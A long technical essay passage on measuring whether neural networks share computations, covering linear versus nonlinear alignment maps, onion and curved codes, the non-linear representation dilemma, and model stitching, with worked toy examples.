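All of these recodings, which the network can absorb without extra units or layers, are linear, so a test that allows any invertible matrix disregards them. A nonlinear recoding that lowers the score requires extra units and layers. This seems a better argument for linear tests than simplicity is. Yao and colleagues make a related argument that if two settings of a model's weights compute the same function, any quantity that differs between them is a property of the weights, not the model. On their account, any comparison must at least ignore the recodings that an architecture absorbs, and researchers may choose to ignore more. The insert-and-undo construction is usually not part of that minimum, because it needs layers that the original network lacks.

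Nonlinear recodings are less likely because they require extra layers, but they can still occur. Large networks often have more layers than they need, and ordinary training doesn't penalize using the extra ones.

### Computing on encrypted data

A network could also leave the recoding in place and carry out every later step on the recoded activations. In a 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers that allow computation on data without decrypting it, as an extreme example.

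A toy cipher that supports only multiplication shows the principle. It encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. So 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 − 33 = 31. Someone who knows only 8 and 31, and not the numbers they stand for, can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The cipher decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

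Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, which is enough to run any arithmetic circuit. Each step produces an encrypted version of the result it would have produced on the original data. If a network worked this way, it would go through the same steps in the same order as its unencrypted version, but a linear comparison of the two would fail at every internal layer because the plain activations would never appear in the encrypted network.

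Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute with features without representing them in a straightforward format. They don't suggest that networks learn ciphers. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which they take as a hint that practical constraints push learning systems towards simpler formats.

### When no map exists at all

A poor fit can also mean that the two networks compute differently. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can compute XOR in several ways, which discard different information. For example, one small network has a unit for "at least one input is on" and a unit for "both are on", and subtracts the second from the first. Another has a unit for "only the first input is on" and a unit for "only the second is on", and adds them.

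| Inputs | At least one on, both on | Only first on, only second on | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The subtracting network has the same activation for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the adding network has different ones, so no function of the subtracting network's activations can fully recover the adding network's. The reverse map fails too, because the adding network has the same activation for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the subtracting network doesn't. When the four inputs are equally likely, the best linear map has an R² of 1/3 in either direction. No nonlinear map does better, because the linear map already predicts the average target activation for each distinct source activation.

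That is the same score as for $v$ in the shear pair with $k = 1$. There, the two thirds that the linear map misses are present in a form it can't recover, whereas here they are absent. The linear score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Most people would say that the XOR networks solve the task differently, because they have the same outputs but different intermediate results. On that view, a low score is correct.

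Lampinen and colleagues apply this to a common practice in neuroscience. To judge how well a model predicts a brain, researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat that as the "noise ceiling", the most any model could achieve. But if two people compute the same thing in incompatible ways, the part that doesn't transfer between them isn't noise. A model could reach the ceiling and still miss features that matter in both brains.

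The more often nonlinear recodings hide a shared computation, the weaker a poor linear fit is as evidence that two AI models don't share one. In the earlier worked example, 20% of pairs that didn't share a computation failed the test, compared with only 5% of pairs that did. If nonlinear recodings raised that 5% to 20%, failing the test would be no evidence about whether a pair shares a computation.

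### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of networks learning a nonlinear code, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that updates a single activation as it reads a sequence one token at a time. The networks had to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. All the information about the sequence had to pass through the activation at the end of the reading phase. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

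Under the linear representation hypothesis, we would expect each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. The smallest networks instead appear to give each symbol one direction and encode its position by magnitude, adding each later symbol at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the symbol with the largest magnitude before it can read the next.

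A miniature version with one unit and three tokens shows why this defeats a linear map. Let each token $x_j$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be

$$h = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_3$$

The sequence (−1, +1, +1) gives $h = -0.25$, which is negative, so the first token is −1. Subtracting that token leaves 0.75, so the second token is +1. Subtracting half of the second token leaves 0.25, so the third is +1. This procedure recovers every sequence exactly, but a linear map from $h$ has an R² of only 0.76 for the first token, 0.19 for the second and 0.05 for the third. In the opposite direction the fit is perfect, since $h$ is a weighted sum of the tokens. Someone who fitted only a map from a network with one unit per token to the onion network would therefore not discover that the reverse map fits poorly.

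Csordás and colleagues tested the real networks by intervening on their activations. To test the linear hypothesis, they learned a rotation of the activation, assigned some of the rotated coordinates to each position, and swapped those coordinates between sequences. They also tried assigning coordinates to pairs of neighbouring tokens. To test the onion hypothesis, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. They then replaced a token by subtracting the old symbol's vector and adding the new one's at the scale for that position. The table gives the proportion of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

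| Units | Linear, single tokens | Linear, token pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have linear subspaces for each position, so its success isn't enough to show that a code is nonlinear. The evidence for nonlinearity is that the linear interventions failed on the small networks. The search could in principle have missed linear subspaces that were there, but the same method succeeded on small control networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs.

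Those control networks help explain when onion codes arise. A network that receives each token it has just produced can subtract that token before producing the next, so it gets another step of computation for each layer of the onion. Networks of the same size without this feedback learned linear codes. Csordás and colleagues also trained probes on the 64-unit onion networks. Neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear network could read out the whole sequence at once, but probes that read one token at a time could recover it.

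Space also matters, because a separate direction for every symbol in every position would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper gives 300), and there are only 64 units. The onion code needs only 30 directions. So the nonlinear code appeared where space was limited and the readout had enough steps to undo it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that language models could face a similar pressure, because they store very many features in a relatively small residual stream. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that an onion code suits reading a sequence in order or in reverse, but not looking up items in arbitrary order.

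### Curved codes in language models

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is some evidence that such variables are uncommon, but it also reflects where researchers have looked. Geiger and colleagues themselves say that most work on language models assumes linear transformations will reveal the causal structure if it exists. A year earlier, Csordás and colleagues had complained that the field was converging on methods that can find only linear codes.

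A code that curves, rather than lying along a single direction, is not necessarily hidden from a linear map. Among the curved codes researchers have found, Lee and colleagues list circles for days and months, spirals for numbers in addition problems, and another spiral for the periodic table in a model with 70 billion parameters. A circle lies in a plane, and a matrix can map one plane to another. Yao and colleagues make this point about the weekday circle, which needs two dimensions but is still compatible with linearity.

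The result of a comparison depends on whether the second network uses a similar curve. Suppose one network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, in calendar order, and all days are equally common. How well a linear map from this network fits depends on how the second network stores the day.

| How the second network stores the day | R² |
|---|---|
| The same circle, rotated or squashed into an ellipse | 1 |
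| One unit per day | 0.33 |
| A circle in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday | 0 |

Every version identifies the day exactly. With one unit per day, the activations vary in six dimensions, and a linear map from the circle can predict only two of them. A linear classifier could still pick out any single day from the circle, since a straight line can separate each point from the other six. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a high R² between networks.

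Separately trained language models probably don't learn such an odd order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, cite evidence that the statistics of the training data shape these curves, which should push models towards the calendar order. They also tested whether the curves affect what a model does. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

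They then replaced the model's activation with points along a path between two answers. On a path that followed the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the days in order. On a straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words. By their measure, outputs on the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those on the straight path. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly, and the resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. So the curvature has a causal role in the model's outputs.

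Straight-line distance can be a poor guide to such a code. For ages, distances along the curve correlated at 0.999 with the corresponding distances between outputs, but straight-line distances correlated at only 0.36. RSA with Euclidean distance could therefore give a low score to two networks that stored age along differently bent curves.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found curved representations of less familiar variables. They gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution, so it must have estimated the mean and the spread. As the mean changed, the model's activations moved along a curve. Linear classifiers could still tell nine means apart at every layer, with 87% to 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained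 to separate two neighbouring means worked only for means near those two, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range. Moving the activation in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 changed the predicted mean but also increased the spread.

Neither study quite provides the missing example. Wurgaft and colleagues say that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly, and they leave intermediate variables to future work. In the weekday task, the variable on the curve is the model's answer, a few layers before the output. They also fitted the curves within a 64-dimensional linear subspace, so a linear alignment map could pick out that subspace, and swapping its contents could replace the whole day at once. Geiger and colleagues had already noted that language models have such features, which they describe as multidimensional but linear.

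Sarfati and colleagues' model comes closer to a counterexample. If the mean and the spread occupied separate linear subspaces, and nothing else in the activation varied with them, the activation would be the sum of a part that depends on the mean and a part that depends on the spread. They tried and failed to reconstruct the activations for all combinations by adding the two curves. The two variables are therefore entangled in a way that a simple linear description leaves out. A linear subspace could still control the mean alone, though, and the estimates are again very close to the model's output. A clear counterexample would be an intermediate result, such as the digit carried in an addition, that researchers could change through a nonlinear recoding but not through any linear one.

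## Does allowing nonlinear maps solve the problem?

A nonlinear map, such as a small neural network, can fit where a linear one fails, as the quadratic map did in the shear pair. But allowing nonlinear maps doesn't help with the AND/XOR pair, because the identity map is still allowed and already fits. And because a flexible enough map fits nearly every pair of networks, a good fit with one is little evidence that two networks share a computation.

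### A perfect fit for almost any pair

Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the parts of two networks up to the layers we are comparing. Suppose that A never gives two different inputs the same activation. A's activation then determines the input, so we can define

$$T(h) = f_B\big(f_A^{-1}(h)\big)$$

This map undoes A and applies B. It predicts B's activation perfectly on every input, whatever the two networks compute, even if A's weights are random. If B doesn't merge inputs either, the same construction works in the other direction.

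If nonlinear maps are allowed, a perfect map from A to B exists exactly when B merges every pair of inputs that A merges. This is why no map, linear or not, connected the adding and subtracting versions of XOR. If neither network merges any inputs, a perfect fit shows only that both preserve all the information about the input.

Allowing nonlinear maps can make matters worse, as a small change to the variance pair shows. Suppose we add $0.001b$ to the first network's second unit, so that the network's activation is $(10s,\ a + 0.001b)$. A linear map predicts $b$ from this with an R² of about one in a million. But the second unit now takes four values, ±1.001 and ±0.999, one for each combination of $a$ and $b$, so a nonlinear map can recover $b$ and predict the other network's activation, $(10s, b)$, exactly. The R² for the whole activation rises from 0.99 with a linear map to 1 with a nonlinear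 one, although the networks' outputs, rounded to whole numbers, still agree only half the time.

Networks seem to keep such traces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different texts different activations at every layer. Two given texts get the same activation only if some weight equals one exact value, which has probability 0. Because there are only countably many pairs of texts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also 0. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and covers only untrained transformers. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activation.

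However, training had moved some of those activations closer together. In the last hidden layer, the closest activations were roughly 0.0003 apart for inputs with the same output and 0.09 apart for inputs with different outputs. An unrestricted map can magnify either gap as much as necessary, but a map that researchers have to train may not magnify the smaller gap enough.

Requiring the map to be invertible doesn't help much. When neither network gives two inputs the same activations, $T$ is already invertible on the activations. And in two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can send any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. BERT-INN fits invertible neural networks between retrained copies of BERT, an early language model. A close fit between two BERTs would mean little unless we knew how well the same method fits a BERT to an unrelated or untrained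 network.

With an unrestricted map, nearly all pairs of networks that share a computation pass the test, but so do nearly all pairs that don't. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

### Any algorithm in any network

One might hope that interventions would avoid this, since they test how a network uses its activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that they don't if the alignment map (the invertible recoding that picks out where a variable is) can be any function at all. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

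- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- No layer merges two inputs.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
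- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values that some input or earlier intervention produces. These are the interventions researchers normally test, so the theorem implies an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes the AND of two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has a layer of two units with a different activation for each of the four inputs. The algorithm stores $x_1$ in a variable $B$ and then outputs $B$ AND $x_2$. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let the alignment map send the activation for input $n$ to the pair $(n, n)$. We assign the first coordinate to $B$ and leave the second as the spare.

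If we now swap $B$ from input 3 into input 2, the recoded activation becomes (3, 2). In the algorithm, $B$ is 1 because input 3 is (1, 0), and $x_2$ is 1 because input 2 is (0, 1), so the answer should be 1. No input produces the pair (3, 2), so we can let it stand for any unassigned activation on which the network outputs 1, such as a point very close to the activation for (1, 1).

There are 12 such mixed pairs. The map must send three of them to activations that make the network output 1, and the other nine to activations that make it output 0. If it sends each pair to a different activation, the map stays invertible and the network matches the algorithm on all 16 swaps. This works however the network computes AND. If the algorithm had stored something else in $B$, we would only have to change where the map sends some of the mixed pairs.

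The full proof does the same for longer lists of inputs and for several layers. There are only countably many activations but uncountably many real numbers, so each coordinate can identify the whole activation by itself. The coordinate for a variable therefore determines that variable's value, and the spare coordinate identifies the base input. Because networks are continuous, a whole region of activations produces each answer, and that region contains enough points for every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues apply this construction one layer at a time and then extend the map to the activations that no swap uses.

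In this construction, the alignment map itself performs the algorithm's computation. It identifies which inputs were used in the swap, computes the answer the algorithm would give, and outputs an activation that makes the readout produce that answer.

Some of the conditions may not hold. Inputs that vary continuously aren't countable, and layers with ReLUs can give different inputs the same output. A language model may be unable to produce some words because its last layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has words, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

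The construction hardly uses the condition that the network must be correct. The network's own answer matters only when the base and the source are the same input, which is true of $n$ of the $n^2$ swaps when there are $n$ inputs. Every other swap gives a new pair whose answer we can choose. So a network that gets every input wrong could still have an IIA of $1 - 1/n$, as long as its readout can produce each answer. That is 75% for the AND example and 99.9% for 1,000 inputs.

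Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with earlier arguments by the philosophers Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) that, under loose definitions of "implementing a program", almost any physical system implements almost any program. A common reply was that the system's parts must have the same causal relations as the program's parts. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if any recoding of the parts is allowed.

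### High scores on untrained networks

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They used three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, and the researchers searched for the best set of units. The linear map is a rotation or reflection. The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network, a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output, and adding layers makes it more flexible. They trained each map on examples of swaps and scored it on swaps that weren't in the training data.

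Their first task was the same-or-different task with two pairs of objects, where each object is a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. They tested three algorithms:

- one that judges each pair separately and then compares the results;
- one that stores only the judgement of the first pair;
- one that merely copies the first object and does everything else in a single step.

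With linear maps, the first two algorithms fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. A researcher would naturally conclude that the network makes the two judgements early and then combines them. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in all three layers, so the more flexible test was less informative here.

The nonlinear maps were then applied to networks with random weights, which had never learned to judge anything. At the first layer, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that judges both pairs. This was the best of five attempts, and guessing would score about 50%.

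The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although according to the theorem a suitable map should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 swaps, and it matched over 99% of them. When they trained it on 1,280,000, it matched no more than 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on. The map was probably too small to fit such a complicated function.

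Geiger and colleagues stress this difficulty and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. That is true of the copying algorithm but misleading as a summary of the experiments, because the same kind of map succeeded with the other two algorithms.

The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. A text introduces two people and says that one of them gave something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the text introduces the giver first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

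With nonlinear maps at the middle layer, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, but it fitted the 31-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models less well after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models bunch together in a few directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the result depended on the map. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout, including at step 0. A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

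Sutter and colleagues say they can't give a formal argument for their intuition that the linear map was measuring the real mechanism. They also point out that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even the linear map may have learned part of the task.

### How much should the map be allowed to do?

Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we will miss codes like the onion codes in small recurrent networks, but if we allow any map, every network passes the test. A compromise requires weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do that.

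One option is to fix the family of maps before looking at the results. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to think that the features in question are linear, and deciding this case by case. A more general reason to choose linear maps is that ordinary layers can absorb linear recodings without extra computation. Fixing the family in advance also stops a researcher from trying more and more flexible maps until one fits. But it doesn't make a failure any easier to interpret, because the variable may be present in a form that no map in the family can capture.

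Another option is to report the whole curve of accuracy against map complexity, which contains more information than any single score. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, the linear map clearly separates the trained model from the untrained one, but the eight-layer map barely does. The same approach would work for maps between two networks if researchers plotted R² for linear, slightly nonlinear and very nonlinear maps, both for the networks being studied and for pairs that don't share the computation.

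Unfortunately, the curve depends on how we measure complexity. In the shear pair with $k = 1$, a polynomial of degree 2 recovers $v$ from the other network's activation. In the altered variance pair, write $y$ for the unit that holds $a + 0.001b$. A polynomial of degree 3 then recovers $b$ almost exactly:

$$b \approx 500\,y\,(y^2 - 1)$$

The two maps are about equally simple if we judge them by degree. But the first map, for the networks with identical outputs, magnifies small differences in the activation at most about 6 times for values of $u$ between −3 and 3, while the second, for the networks with unrelated outputs, magnifies them about 1,000 times. The first map is far simpler by that measure. Magnification seems the better guide here, because a readout that relied on such tiny differences would be very fragile, but it may not be the better guide in every network.

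Researchers who used probes had the same debate several years earlier. A linear probe may miss information that is present, but a powerful probe may learn the task on its own and succeed on almost any activation that still contains the input. Sutter and colleagues recount several responses and say that none settled the debate. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for how much a probe could memorise. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Voita and Titov (2020) measured how briefly one could describe the labels with the probe's help, and others trained probes without labels.

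The precedent is discouraging because interventions were supposed to show more than probes do. With an unrestricted alignment map, an intervention may show only that the information is present, which a probe already shows.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The maps in the theorem amount to enormous lookup tables, so it is natural to require that they also work on inputs not used to fit them. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the Pythia models and found that IIA was low when the test texts contained different names from the training texts. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to identify who was giving something to whom.

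Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should predict behaviour in new cases, which leads to the same demand. They add that most tasks have no exact boundaries, and they warn that more powerful methods for finding variables are also more capable of overfitting.

They also cite a positive example from Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear alignment maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped predict which variations of a task the model would get right. One task was to determine whether a price fell between two numbers, and the variations gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tended to succeed when it applied the algorithm it already used to the new wording.

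Generalisation is a good test for memorisation, but it doesn't rule out input carry-over. If A's layer holds only a rotated copy of the input, the map $T$ still works on every input, because $T$ itself contains B's whole computation up to the matched layer.

Something similar probably happened in the untrained network for the same-or-different task. The inputs were random lists of numbers, so the test swaps almost certainly involved objects that were not in the map's training data. Memorisation can't easily explain an IIA of over 80% on such objects, so it is more likely that the map itself learned to compare them.

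We should ask for a map that generalises but is too weak to carry out the computation itself. A linear map is often weak enough. For instance, it can't compute the XNOR of two bits that a layer stores separately, so if it recovers the XNOR, the network must have already computed it. But the network needn't have learned to do this in training. A wide layer with random weights and ReLUs contains so many mixtures of its inputs that weighted sums of them can approximate many nonlinear functions. An untrained network of the same shape is therefore a useful comparison even for linear maps.

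### Which variables may a map mix?

Recent work on block identifiability suggests a different limit. A block is a group of units that together represent one concept, and methods for learning blocks often identify a block without determining how its units encode the concept. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which recodings preserve the blocks' causal meaning in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*

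They assume that each block already corresponds to one variable of an algorithm, and that setting a whole block to a fixed value has the same effect as setting that variable. They then prove that the only recodings guaranteed to preserve every such correspondence are those that do no more than recode each block separately, in any invertible way, and move units to new positions. The researcher has to keep track of where each block has gone.

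In their example of a break, a recoding replaces the bits $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2,\ x_2)$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 in the original then corresponds to copying the second unit into the first in the recoded version. The copied value depends on the current input, so the operation no longer sets one block to a fixed value.

This limit applies to both linear and nonlinear maps. We can see this by comparing three ways that a second network might store the two numbers in the activation $(u, v)$ from the shear pair, treating each unit as a block. The R² is for a linear map from the second network back to the first.

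| Second network's activation | Linear R² | Can one fix $v$ by fixing one unit? |
|---|---|---|
| $(u,\ v^3)$ | 0.80 | Yes |
| $(u,\ v + u^2)$ | 0.67 | No |
| $(u, v)$ rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | No |

To fix $v$ at 2 in the first case, we set the second unit to 8 for every input. In the second case, we would need to set it to $2 + u^2$, which changes with the input. A linear test penalises the first recoding, although it keeps the variables separate, and gives full marks to the rotation, which mixes them. (An alignment map can undo the rotation first.)

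The table gives some support to the view that the shear pair doesn't share variables in a strong sense. It also suggests that nonlinear maps are less dangerous when they act on one variable at a time. The XNOR recoding turned one circuit into the other by combining two variables, and the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem also combine variables, putting information about the entire input into every coordinate.

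The guarantee covers every possible correspondence, but a particular one may still hold after a recoding that mixes blocks. Suppose one block holds two bits and the algorithm uses only their XOR. If a recoding XORs the same outside bit into both, the changes cancel and their XOR stays the same.

Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with artificial data. They trained one reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct the data, using an architecture that matched how they had generated it. Four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. To change one concept, they edited its block in the reference network. They then carried the edit over to each of the four and compared the results with what the true change would have produced. The error was at most 1.2% of the variance, compared with about 0.7% in the reference network.

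The maps used to transfer the edits were linear within each block, with a constant added, so the experiment doesn't test the nonlinear recodings that the theorem allows. The researchers also used the true values of the concepts to identify which block held which concept. In a language model, a researcher isn't given the blocks or the algorithm, and searching for both at once with a flexible map leads back to the problem that Sutter and colleagues described.

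## Do swaps and interventions settle the matter?

Scores such as R² and CKA ignore the readout, and unrestricted alignment maps can make any network seem to follow any algorithm. A natural compromise is to keep the map linear and run the readout. Stitching does this by feeding one network's mapped activations into another's readout, while interchange interventions replace only part of an activation. Both methods correct some of R²'s mistakes, but both give high scores to networks that compute different things.

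### How stitching works

The network that supplies the activations is the sender, and the one that supplies the readout is the receiver. A researcher picks a layer in each, freezes all the weights, and inserts a linear map between the sender's layer and the receiver's readout. Each test input runs through the sender up to the chosen layer, then through the map and the receiver's readout. The score is usually the combined network's accuracy divided by the receiver's own accuracy.

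The only thing to fit is the map $T$, and there are two main ways to fit it. Write $f_A$ for the sender up to the chosen layer, $f_B$ for the receiver up to its layer, and $g_B$ for the receiver's readout. Direct matching makes the mapped activation resemble the receiver's own activation on the same input:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T f_A(x) - f_B(x) \rVert^2$$

This is ordinary regression, and the readout plays no part until the map is finished. Task-loss matching instead trains the map on the combined network's errors:

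$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(g_B(T f_A(x)),\ y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures error, and $y$ is the correct label or the receiver's own output. The formula does not require the mapped activation to resemble anything the receiver normally produces.

### The small examples under stitching

The next table shows the results of applying both methods to the small networks from earlier sections. The last two columns show how often the combined network's output agrees with the receiver's own.

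| Sender → receiver | Do the two networks' outputs agree? | R² | Direct matching | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND → XOR | On 25% of inputs | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Variance pair, first → second | On 50% | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| Shear pair, A → B ($k = 3$) | Always | 0.10 | 57% | 100% |
| Shear pair, B → A ($k = 3$) | Always | 0.53 | 57% | 70% |
| Subtracting XOR → adding XOR | Always | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |

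Stitching gives the right answer for the variance pair. The sender's representation contains no information about $b$, the small signal that the receiver outputs, so no map from it can predict $b$ better than guessing, regardless of the R².

For the AND/XOR pair, the identity map gives a perfect score when the combined network is tested on reproducing the receiver's behaviour. Testing it on the sender's behaviour doesn't expose the difference between the networks either, because the map that sends $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ to $(h_3, 0, 0)$ makes the XOR readout, $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$, output $h_3$, which is the AND. So a linear stitch can make the receiver behave like itself or like the sender, and neither result shows that the original networks behave alike.

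Task-loss matching can find a map that gives correct outputs where the best direct match fails, as the shear pair shows. Network A has the activation $(u, v)$, and B has $(u, v + ku^2)$ and a readout that subtracts $ku^2$. The best direct match sends $(u, v)$ to $(u, v + k)$, since $k$ is the average of $ku^2$. B's readout then computes $v + k - ku^2$, which often has a different sign from $v$, so the output is often wrong. Task-loss matching can avoid this by sending $(u, v)$ to $(0, v)$. With the first unit at 0, the readout subtracts 0 and outputs the sign of $v$, which is correct on every input.

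This map succeeds by collapsing a two-dimensional set of activations onto a line. B could produce every point on that line from an input with $u = 0$, so we wouldn't notice anything odd by inspecting the stitched activations one at a time. We would have to compare them across inputs to see that the first unit no longer varies. The stitch also doesn't test the part of B's readout that handles $u$, so its success is no evidence about whether A has a counterpart to that part.

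Stitching from B to A works less well, because neither a linear map nor A's readout can subtract $ku^2$. The best linear stitch agrees with A on about 80% of inputs for $k = 1$ and 70% for $k = 3$, and approaches 50% as $k$ grows. A researcher who tested only one direction would therefore report perfect compatibility if it was A to B, or a poor match if it was B to A.

The two XOR networks in the last row solve the task with different intermediate results, which one network subtracts and the other adds. The subtracting network has the same activation for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the adding network has two different activations for them, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Direct matching therefore has to map the subtracting network's activation to the average of those two, (½, ½). The adding network never produces (½, ½) itself, but its readout adds the halves and gets the right answer. Stitching in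 the opposite direction also works. So a perfect stitch in both directions, even by direct matching, doesn't show that two networks share variables.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, can bound the error of a stitched network. Low alignment doesn't imply a large error, however. From A to B at $k = 3$, the linear CKA is 0.07, but the task-loss stitch is perfect.

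### Stitches between layers that do different jobs

Something very like the shear example happens in trained image networks. Early work on stitching mostly connected corresponding layers of identically designed networks, and high accuracy seemed to show that the layers were interchangeable. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets of different depths to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, each with over 90% accuracy. They then stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks at every combination of layers, using task loss.

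They could stitch a sender layer with high accuracy into nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected each layer to match only one or two. For example, the last block of one network could feed the first block of another. As a control, they used untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy was low except at a few extreme combinations of layers, so the maps weren't powerful enough to do the task by themselves.

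Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might keep far more detail about the picture than people assume, or the map might be giving the receiver unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right label. To decide, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. They expected task-loss maps to be worse than directly trained ones by orders of magnitude. Task-loss maps were usually worse, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than expected, and they called the result inconclusive.

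A simple argument supports the explanation based on unrealistic activations. Suppose a late sender layer gathers the pictures of each class into a tight cluster, as the last layers of classifiers tend to do. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten points. It can therefore send each class to an activation that the receiver labels correctly, wherever the receiver's layer is. The stitched activations then lie close to a flat surface of at most nine dimensions. Mapping an early layer to a late one is harder because the map would have to replace the layers it skips.

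Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found more direct evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used them to check each method of measuring similarity in two ways. Within one network, the method should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Between two copies trained from different random starts, it should rate each layer as most similar to the corresponding one. The table gives the percentage of layers that each method identified correctly.

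| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two copies, ResNet | Two copies, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, error of the fit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

A layer should match itself better than it matches any other layer, but with task-loss stitching, three quarters of the transformer's layers failed this check. Training started from the direct match, which passes the check every time, and moved the map away from it, so a bad starting point doesn't explain the failures.

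Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detector could almost perfectly separate activations from stitches trained on the task loss from the receiver's own, even though the combined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. This was true even of some stitches from a layer to itself. Stitches fitted by direct matching gave high accuracy only when their activations looked normal.

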